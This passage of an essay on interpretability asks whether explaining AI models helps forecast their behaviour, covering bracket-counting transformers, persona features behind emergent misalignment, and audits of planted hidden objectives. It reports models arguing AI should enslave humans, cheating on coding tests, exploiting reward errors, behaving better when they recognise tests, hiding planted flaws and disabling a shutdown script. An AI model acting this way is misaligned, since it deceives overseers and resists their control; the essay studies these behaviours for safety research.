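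Chirimuuta judges understanding by a test that the philosopher Henk de Regt took from physics. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. The older models pass because they are simple sums that rest on stated assumptions and that people can draw as a circuit, while the neural networks fail. Chirimuuta doubts that better tools will remove the trade-off between prediction and understanding, because a network predicts well by matching a very complicated relationship. Even if someone could write that relationship as an equation, it would have too many terms for anyone to reason with.

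She infers that understanding does not require truth, because the models that provide it are false. This conflicts with Dellsén's view that an explanation may contain falsehoods only where they make no difference. Dellsén could reply that the simple models give understanding only of the simple conditions in which they work. This reply seems to describe the models better, because their false assumptions do make a difference with natural scenes and would mislead a neuroscientist who relied on them there.

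Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that accurate models may be harder to understand but deny that neuroscientists must therefore understand less about the brain. Models are only a means to understanding the brain, and a complicated one may teach scientists a great deal once they have taken it apart and combined what they find with other evidence. For example, Lappalainen and colleagues examined their trained networks of the fly's visual system and found that the direction-detecting cells rely on inhibition that arrives at different times depending on which way an object moves, as experiments had indicated. They could do this because every unit in their networks stood for an identified type of cell. The networks in Chirimuuta's examples have no such correspondence, and she limits her argument to models of that kind. Her trade-off therefore applies to those models, but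 not to all of neuroscience.

The question became more pressing as researchers began to train the kind of network behind language models on large brain recordings. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (The Transmitter, 2026) raises the concern that neuroscientists who could not understand the brain will now have a model of it that they can't understand either. The essay mentions a team that trained a network on recordings, then trained a sparse autoencoder on that network to find out what the first network had learned. It contrasts such models with Hodgkin and Huxley's, which describes the nerve impulse with four variables that a person can keep in mind. It acknowledges that the public, which pays for research, may be content with predictions if they lead to treatments.

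Some researchers would also be content with prediction alone. Gessell, in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, would rather have a model that predicts who will get dementia than one that explains why people get it. Others propose redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control, which is close to the working definition Sharkey and colleagues adopt for interpretability. Chirimuuta rejects this redefinition because a network can predict what a neuron will do without explaining why it computes one thing rather than another.

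The essay's main argument for explanation is that it generalises where bare prediction does not, citing the network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law. In Chirimuuta's own cases, however, the opaque networks performed better than the intelligible models on natural scenes and new days of recording. But these were new inputs to much the same system. Doctors who want to prevent dementia have to change the system, for instance with a drug that no patient in the data has taken. A model that only predicts which patients will fall ill could help them choose whom to treat, but they would need to know something about the cause to choose the drug.

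## Interpretability: where explaining and forecasting come apart

Researchers who study AI models can test whether an explanation helps with forecasting more directly than neuroscientists can, because they can train hundreds of nearly identical networks and run each one on any input. Yet they have mostly tested explanations by disabling or altering components, which tests predictions about the effects of an intervention rather than forecasts of behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes predicting behaviour among the field's aims. It adds that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

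### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to answer yes or no to strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, the answer is yes if a string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket to close. Each training string either satisfied both rules, like `(()())`, or broke both, like `(()`. The rules give different answers only for strings such as `())(()`.

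```
position               1    2    3    4    5    6
bracket                (    )    )    (    (    )
opened so far          1    1    1    2    3    3
closed so far          0    1    2    2    2    3
opened minus closed    1    0   -1    0    1    0
```

Three brackets open and three close, so the counting rule gives yes. But by the third position, two brackets have closed and only one has opened. The bottom row falls below zero there, so the nesting rule gives no.

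All 270 networks got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On 1,000 new strings for which the rules give different answers, some networks followed the counting rule, some mostly followed the nesting rule, and others fell in between. Eighteen single-layer networks instead answered yes whenever the string began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this test for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those that break the rules. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that the finished networks suppress it only on familiar input.

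The team then tried to forecast which rule each network would follow from how its attention heads behaved on familiar strings alone. At the end of a string, each head gives different weights to the earlier positions. Some heads consistently gave more weight, or consistently less, to positions where the bottom row is negative than to all the others. The team guessed that networks with such "hierarchical" heads would nest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. The method missed about a third of the networks that nested.

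The team also tried to pick out the nesting networks from their training settings alone, such as the number of layers, and this sometimes worked better than using the internals. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecast based on | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with a new combination of settings |
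|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Looking inside the networks therefore helped most when there was no track record, as is often the case for developers of a new kind of model.

### A sign that is not a cause

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a network nest less. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to give equal weight to all earlier positions. Networks with one kind of hierarchical head, which always gives more weight to the negative positions, did nest less. Networks with another kind, whose weighting depends on how the string ends, nested *more*. Heads of the second kind were just as good a sign of nesting, even though they reduced it. Disabling heads one at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects. The team conjectures that these heads are spandrels, by-products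 of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on new strings.

The reversal did not hold in every test, so the team calls it "a proof of existence" and not a general result. It appeared when the team sorted heads by what they did on *new* strings, where a quarter of the second kind change their preference. When the team sorted heads by what they did on familiar strings, as it had for the forecast, disabling either kind tended to reduce nesting. The team also studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. A similar head helped to forecast which rule a model would follow, but disabling it made almost no difference.

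Another of its findings may matter more in practice. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often greatly changed the answers to new strings. Across the networks, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. So a component that seems unimportant on familiar data may matter a lot elsewhere. The flattery team could have disabled each component of its model in turn on recorded conversations and still learned little about which ones matter in the medical service.

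Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side of an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists want theories to describe what exists, while instrumentalists ask only that theories predict what people can observe. Li and colleagues treat hierarchical structure as part of a scientist's model of the network. They consider it acceptable if its traces allow good forecasts, whether or not the network uses the heads to apply the rule.

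This is reasonable if the goal is only to forecast. Doctors can use Koplik spots to predict measles without thinking that the spots cause the fever. But changing a sign may not change what it predicts in the expected way, and a developer who tried to make a network nest by encouraging the second kind of head might get the opposite result. Forecasts from signs also depend on many cases to learn from, and Li's team had 270 networks while the flattery team has one.

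### Where causes forecast better

For a single model, knowing the cause of a behavior can help predict it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of a model's answers would be correct. They worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. In one task, the model has to decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had located the activations that represent the comparison between the price and the limits.

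In their best method, the researchers start with a question the model is known to answer correctly and replace its activations for the comparison with those from a new question. If the model now gives the same answer it gave to the new question, and does so for many different starting questions, that answer probably came from the usual mechanism and is probably right. If the answers differ, something else in the new question influenced the model.

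The researchers compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the question. Scores work as they did in the bracket study, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Method | Familiar price questions | Currency format changed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
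| Transplanting the causal activations | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Someone who saw only the first column would have chosen the probe, which had evidently learned to rely on something that accompanied correct answers only in familiar questions. In ten tests with altered questions, transplanting did best in eight and improved the average score by almost 14% over earlier methods. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it did no better than using the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions share little except their format, so researchers know only a small part of how the model answers them.

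These results are compatible with those of Li's team. A sign that isn't a cause can distinguish between whole networks if it reliably develops alongside the rule. To judge one answer from one network, it helps to know whether the network reached that answer in its usual way. A cause can also be a poor predictor. Huang's team found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but were little help in predicting whether it was right, probably because the model computes them correctly either way.

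An important limit of the method is that it can check an answer only after the model has given it. The developer could use it to warn a user of the medical service that a particular reply is unreliable, but not to estimate beforehand how many such replies there will be.

It is also unclear how well such methods will work on harder tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, July 2026) announced a competition to judge from a model's internals whether it would still solve an olympiad-level mathematics problem it had answered correctly if the problem were changed. In the paper's first attempts, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures have wide margins of error.

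### A predicted illusion

An explanation can also lead researchers to a failure they would not otherwise have looked for. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines where to end a line in fixed-width text. The model receives text as a sequence of numbers that stand for words or parts of words, so it has to compute the length of a line, which people can see.

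In the team's main example, lines hold about 50 characters, and the last one so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line, and it gave this a probability of 0.79. A shorter word, such as "tin", would have fit. The team found that the model keeps a running count of characters since the last line break. Certain attention heads compare this count with the usual line width to estimate the room left, and later components compare that room with the length of the next word. Replacing the internal count with a different one changed whether the model started a new line.

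The counting heads normally attend to the previous line break. But the team noticed that in records of changes to computer code, they also attend to the symbols "@@", which mark where a new passage starts. This suggested that putting "@@" into ordinary prose should draw attention away from the line break and disrupt the count. When the researchers inserted it without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to "@@" as expected, and the model's prediction of a line break was disrupted. They then tried 180 other pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect on the prediction, and the few that disrupted it badly were mostly symbols used in code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to affect the prediction more.

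This is a surprising behavioural forecast, because someone who had only watched the model wrap text would not have thought of trying "@@". But the researchers chose a task that the model does very well because they expect such tasks to have clearer mechanisms, and the mechanisms behind flattery may be less clear. The forecast also covers only the effect of a particular kind of input, not how often the model will misplace a line break in ordinary use.

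### An explanation that came after the surprise

The most closely studied recent explanation in interpretability concerns an effect that researchers did not foresee. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for code, with insecure code as the answers. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and argued that AI should enslave humans. Experts the team surveyed before publication did not expect this. The effect, now called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security course.

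A few months later Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, proposed an explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of 1,000 features that had become more active. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally dubious characters. The team suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then strengthen the characters who give such answers, along with their other habits.

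At this stage the explanation was largely an accommodation, since the team had selected the features using models it already knew to be misaligned. But it also led to new observations. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, though the model still scored 0% on the test for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

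Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning, though they admit that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could produce it on demand. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes other researchers' work on "persona vectors", patterns of activation that correspond to traits such as malice. How far fine-tuning shifts a model along one of these patterns correlates strongly with how much of the trait it then shows. To give an even earlier warning, these researchers propose measuring training data against the patterns and flagging suspicious data before anyone trains on it.

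Some later experiments have supported the explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified a set of persona patterns in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so they could not have fitted the patterns to the misaligned model. Blocking those patterns throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%.

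A different test went less well. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web pages for text that activates these features and found many pages about villains and domination. If strengthening the features is enough to cause misalignment, fine-tuning on such pages should cause it too.

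| Fine-tuning data | Highest rate of misaligned answers | Incoherent answers in the same model |
|---|---|---|
| The web pages, lightly cleaned up | 4.6% | 32% |
| Questions and answers that an AI wrote from the same pages | 10.8% | 5% |

Fine-tuning on the web pages alone mostly made the models incoherent, perhaps because models trained to answer questions can't learn much from text in another form. Questions and answers based on randomly chosen pages produced less misalignment than those based on the villains, so the content mattered as well as the form. Fine-tuning on the original pages still made the targeted feature more active in 21 of 23 trials, so a rise in a persona feature is not enough to forecast misalignment. The early warning at 5% bad data should be treated with caution for this reason.

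Researchers have been amending the explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them restores good behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it explains all of the model's behaviour. Douglas would allow such repairs as long as they lead to new tests, and so far they have. The explanation now helps researchers predict what certain interventions will do, but developers can't yet use it to predict how often a model trained on a given dataset will misbehave.

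### Tidy features that mislead

Sparse autoencoders helped to explain emergent misalignment, but they have disappointed researchers who hoped to use them for forecasting. These researchers expected a probe built from a few meaningful features to work better on new data than one trained on the raw activations, which could rely on incidental patterns. In 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a proxy task, detecting kinds of harmful requests that were absent from the training data. Ordinary probes did better than those built from sparse autoencoders. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 datasets, including cases where examples were scarce, mislabelled or unlike the training data. Probes built from sparse autoencoders sometimes did better but had no consistent advantage.

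The features can also give a false impression. Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They used a common automatic check, in which one AI model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which passages activate it. Features from the random models scored about as well as those from trained models.

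Even a random network passes on information about which words it has received, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that responds to a particular word. Features for more abstract ideas appeared mostly in the trained models. But if interpretable features are about as common in a network that has learned nothing, finding them is almost no evidence of what a network has learned. The result resembles the brain-like rhythms that Jonas and Kording found in a microprocessor. Both teams could recognise that their results were misleading only because they had a case where they already knew the answer.

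Sparse autoencoders also don't always find the same features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large ones on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting point, and only about 30% of the features matched. Two teams could therefore describe the same model with largely different lists of features that both look convincing.

Arora and colleagues found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, so the search for better units than neurons may have been partly unnecessary. But this finding is about structure, and researchers who knew each neuron's job still would not know what the model will do when thousands of neurons act together on an unfamiliar input, just as biologists could not predict a worm's behaviour from its wiring diagram. To forecast the model's behaviour, they would have to use the neurons' jobs to predict its answer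 and then check the prediction.

### Is it cheaper to run the model?

Perhaps nobody should expect such forecasts. In *The limited upside of interpretability*, published in late 2022, Peter Park (not the philosopher who defended Bird) argued that the most efficient way to predict a complex AI system is usually to run it. His argument relies on computational irreducibility. Astronomers can calculate where the earth will be in a million years without following it through every orbit, but the only way to learn a later state of an irreducible system is to let it go through all the earlier ones. Some ecologists think many ecosystems are irreducible, and Park expects advanced AI systems to be too, once they interact with a complicated environment.

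Irreducible systems can still be broadly predictable. Ecologists may be able to say roughly which species will make up a forest, even if they can't say which tree will fill a particular gap. Park therefore puts more hope in simple, general models of AI systems than in detailed study of their circuits, but warns that such models can answer only a few questions. Park also cites the Human Brain Project, which spent heavily on simulating a brain from the bottom up and, in Park's view, failed because brains are irreducible.

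The essay drew several replies:

- A commenter named Erik answered that detailed study might reveal just the broad facts that matter. Nobody can predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.
- Another, Beren, listed advantages that neuroscientists lack, such as being able to copy a model and repeat any experiment on it.
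- Beth objected that the argument proves too much. Humans are at least as complex as AI systems, yet people predict one another fairly well from their goals and habits.
- A further commenter thought that irreducibility is a matter of degree, since chemists predict new cases well and ecologists badly, and nobody knows yet which of them interpretability researchers will resemble.

Park accepted much of this but replied that any simplified account rests on assumptions that may fail in an unfamiliar environment. As the last commenter pointed out, that is true of almost every science, so it is a better reason to test such accounts than to give up on them. The comparison with the Human Brain Project is also weak, because the project may have failed through poor planning.

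The experiments with brackets support Park in one respect. Testing a network on a dozen strings like `())(()` would have revealed which rule it followed much faster than any study of its attention. But Li's team knew which strings to try because it had designed the task around two particular rules, and nobody has a list of all the rules that a large language model might have learned. Gurnee's team found a revealing input by studying the mechanism first.

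Running a model also has limits, because it shows what the model answers but not whether the answer is right. Huang's method helps to judge that. Running a model can be dangerous too. Erik gave the example of a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm, so the decisive test would mean letting the disaster happen.

Running the model on many realistic medical conversations is probably the easiest way for the flattery team to learn how often it flatters patients. The team could use the circuit to choose which conversations to include. For example, if the circuit's components respond only when users state a view outright, the team should add conversations in which patients just hint at what they hope to hear, and check whether the model flatters them through some other mechanism.

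## Evidence that can stand in for forecasts of behaviour

The flattery team can test its model only on medical conversations it has collected or made up, because no patient has used the service yet. A correct forecast of how the model behaves with patients would have guarded against fitting the account to known results, provided evidence against rival accounts, tested the account under new conditions and given the developer a figure to plan with. Researchers who can't make such forecasts have to rely on other evidence, which usually does one or two of these things well and the rest badly.

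### Changing the proposed cause

If researchers have found the cause of a behaviour, changing the cause should change the behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. An AI agent reads 30 of a model's responses to the same prompt and picks out anything unexpected. It then proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, usually in 5 to 15 ways. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

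One investigation concerned a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user had asked it to explain a program that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

If max is 10 and min is 2, the computer picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same in both versions, which is strong evidence against the rival explanation that Gemma can't do it. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

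Interventions are good at telling rival explanations apart. They also guide action when people can use the same change in practice. For example, a programmer who wants a correct answer from Gemma can rename the parameters, as in this experiment. But the experiment can't show how often Gemma will misread programs, because that depends on how often users choose misleading names.

Researchers can also change what happens inside a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one network to turn a model's activations into a written description and another to turn the description back into activations. They rewarded the pair when the rebuilt activations were close to the originals. They then gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description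 at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", which the model went on to use as its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations.

With a strong enough push, the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". But the push worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. This partial result is hard to interpret because the model may have stored its plan in other places too, the description may have lost part of the plan, or the account may be incomplete.

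A complete success can also mislead. Tying a weight to a man's ankle could make him limp, but that wouldn't show why he was limping yesterday. Similarly, if the flattery team produces flattery by adding a pattern to its model's activations, the model's ordinary flattery may have a different cause. Removing the pattern during ordinary flattery is a better test, but the result holds only for the conversations the team tried. In the bracket experiment, for example, disabling heads had little effect on familiar strings but often changed the answers to new ones.

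### Finding a flaw that someone planted

Interpretability researchers can test their methods against a known answer, as in the microprocessor study, while hiding that answer from the investigators. One group trains a flaw into a model, and another group looks for it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please the programs that score answers during training, including by exploiting supposed errors in those programs. The model would, for example, add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then searched for the hidden objective, and three found it. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, which included documents describing the supposed errors. Their success is therefore weaker evidence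 for interpretability than it would be without that access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model. Agents given written descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data.

A single model can't show which methods work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, or inventing citations. The researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it, and they trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

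The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. That tool used a second AI model to write the openings of many texts, which the investigated model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but made the agent slightly less successful with those that researchers had trained hardest not to confess. The agent's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

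Some of these tools found good evidence that the agent failed to use. On models that cheat at programming tests, sparse autoencoders picked out features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The problem affected behavioural tools too. One planted behaviour was deferring to users even when they are wrong, which is close to the flattery team's problem. The agent found it in 17 of 64 runs through ordinary conversation alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read a set of test conversations. But these conversations made it worse at finding several other behaviours.

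Planted flaws are useful mainly because they guard against a convenient story. The answer is fixed beforehand, so investigators who don't know it can't fit their account to it. But someone still has to show that the method being tested also works on flaws that nobody planted, because it might be detecting side effects of the planting instead of the flaws themselves.

The way a behaviour is trained into a model seems to affect how easily these tests detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk appeared about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another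 model's activations. The oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time. When the researchers passed the quirks on by training a second model on the first one's answers, the figure fell to 16.3%, although the second models showed the quirks about as often. This may be because the unnatural style of the original training texts left its own mark on the activations.

Crude training can also make a flaw *harder* to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 released models that follow a hidden rule, such as one about when to recommend buying a car. The original training had damaged some of the models' general abilities. After retraining, one simple tool for reading activations improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. A method may therefore score poorly in an audit because the model is damaged, rather than because the method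 is weak.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether tools that help in audits of planted flaws also help predict unexpected behaviours, using ones their agent had found in ordinary conversations. They showed an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, one of these conversations and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes Opus could also use activation oracles, written descriptions of activations, or sparse autoencoders. All three had helped in earlier audits, but none improved Opus's predictions here or those of two other AI models.

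Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because a planted flaw often appears in the activations as a concept that has no place in the conversation, such as a secret word. In natural cases, the cause is usually already visible in the prompt, but the investigator lacks the link between that cause and the behaviour. The written descriptions of activations explicitly stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

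The experiment covered only three tools, and the researchers did not allow interventions, which would have come close to running the test itself. Some of the edits may also have been impossible to predict by any method. But the experiment is good evidence that a tool that works on planted flaws may not work on natural ones. If the flattery team trained a copy of its model to flatter by a known route and then found that route, it would have checked its method. It would still need separate evidence for its account of the original model.

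### Proxy tasks and simple baselines

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now favour a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers start from a goal that matters for safety and choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task where success would suggest progress towards that goal. The researchers then try every method that might work, starting with the simplest.

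The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It had spent months in 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. Nobody could say how accurate they needed to be, so better scores did not show whether the method was useful. The team learned more from practical tasks, such as the test on harmful requests, in which ordinary probes did better than sparse autoencoders.

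Nanda and colleagues' main example of success is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activation associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Patterns from sparse autoencoders worked no better than ones found by simpler means. The pattern could also have contained something related to bad behaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused some of the misconduct rather than revealed it. Nanda and colleagues think this unlikely but worth checking.

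Simple baselines matter because they can show that a more elaborate method was unnecessary. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a task. They first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to study its activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried a simple baseline on four published cases in which written descriptions of activations had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

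A proxy task can guard against fitting because a method either succeeds on new examples or doesn't. The task also lets researchers compare rival methods. If it is close enough to a real decision, the result can guide that decision. Detecting flattery in recorded medical conversations would be a fairly good proxy for detecting it in the new service.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who works on the theory of intelligent agents, objected that important science seldom starts this way. Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen the practical uses of their theories, especially before they had developed the theories. They might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. Ngo thinks curiosity and a desire for deep truths drive such discoveries, and he fears that AI safety researchers are giving up on understanding intelligence before they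 have seriously tried.

One reply was that the great majority of progress is incremental, and that many researchers sincerely expect incremental work to reduce the risks from AI substantially. This doesn't fully answer Ngo's objection, which was about the few largest advances. Those could be exceptions even if most progress is incremental. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce rarer but larger successes, and they want some of the field to continue with it. They argue only that it already attracts too many researchers because researchers enjoy it. Nobody has good evidence on whether it does, so the dispute is largely about how to divide people's time.

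The two sides are closer on what should count as success. Nanda and colleagues allow researchers to explore freely for a limited period and then choose a proxy task, which can be as simple as testing a surprising prediction. Darwin could have met that demand, even though he couldn't have said what his theory would be good for. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, recall that in 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly 30 cm long and predicted that a moth with a tongue of similar length must exist there. Naturalists found it about four decades later. The long wait supports Ngo in one respect, though, because a team that insisted on a result within a few weeks would have dropped the idea.

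The other danger is that researchers become good at the proxy and neglect the goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Suppose researchers want to detect deception and test their detector on models that write "I should lie now" before lying. They could perfect a detector that recognises this sentence but fails on every model that deceives without announcing it. Nanda and colleagues advise teams to keep looking for ways in which the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace the proxy when it does, but this helps only with differences that somebody thinks of.

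### Agreement between independent methods

William Whewell championed prediction, but he also saw a sign of truth in what he called the consilience of inductions, when conclusions drawn from quite different classes of facts "jump together". Jean Perrin's case for molecules is a famous example. By 1913 he had collected about a dozen ways to calculate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, from phenomena including the viscosity of gases, Brownian motion, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. The results all lay between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. Such close agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist.

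Agreement between methods adds less evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an account initially seems as likely to be true as false, and each test supports a true account 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. The table shows what happens when every test supports the account.

| Tests | Chance of full support if the account is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability that it is true |
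|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Three independent tests | 51.2% | 0.8% | 64 | 98% |
| Three tests, with a shared flaw that fools all of them in 10% of false accounts | 51.2% | 10.1% | 5 | 83% |
| Three tests that always give the same result | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

Three independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In the third row, each test is just as reliable on its own, but the small chance of a shared error removes nearly all the benefit of combining them. Researchers should therefore spend at least as much effort on finding tests that fail for different reasons as on adding more tests.

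Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Written descriptions of its activations suggested that it had inferred from slight clues that the user was not a native English speaker. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. Those pairs would be in the data even if the descriptions were wrong, so the two kinds of evidence support each other well.

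The descriptions by themselves deserve less trust. They sometimes include false details, such as a king whom the text never mentioned, though the general theme is usually right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if the descriptions repeat it at several neighbouring words. But all the descriptions come from one network, which started as a copy of the model it describes, so they could easily share an error. The flattery team would face the same problem if it used the same recorded conversations to confirm its circuit with a probe, a sparse autoencoder and an ablation.

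Even two analyses of the same kind may disagree. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined how much the choice of settings affects the search for a circuit, using GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and the task of identifying the indirect object of a clause. These settings include how to disable components, how to measure the effect, and how large an effect must be to count. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how many components took part.

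Two combinations of settings picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement named many components in the early layers, and the next most common named a few in the late layers. Some of the disagreement was only about circuit size, but when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and asked only which layers mattered most, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. The circuits agreed more often than random circuits of the same size did, so they were not arbitrary. The study covers one small model and one task, and the figures may be different for other models or tasks. But it shows that two teams can agree on a circuit just because they chose the same settings.

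Agreement between methods helps researchers reject accounts that depend on a quirk of one method. It tests an account under new conditions only if at least one of the methods is used under those conditions.

### Proofs and calculated estimates

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers that had learned to pick out the largest number in a short list. They used explanations of how these transformers work to prove a minimum accuracy for them.

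There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them would prove its accuracy, but the proof would be very long, and this method would be impossible for a language model. An explanation makes a shorter proof possible. Roughly, these networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that receives the most. So for each possible largest number, a computer can work out which other numbers would interfere most. If the network still gives the right answer in that worst case, it must also be right on all the easier lists with the same largest number, so the computer doesn't need to check those.

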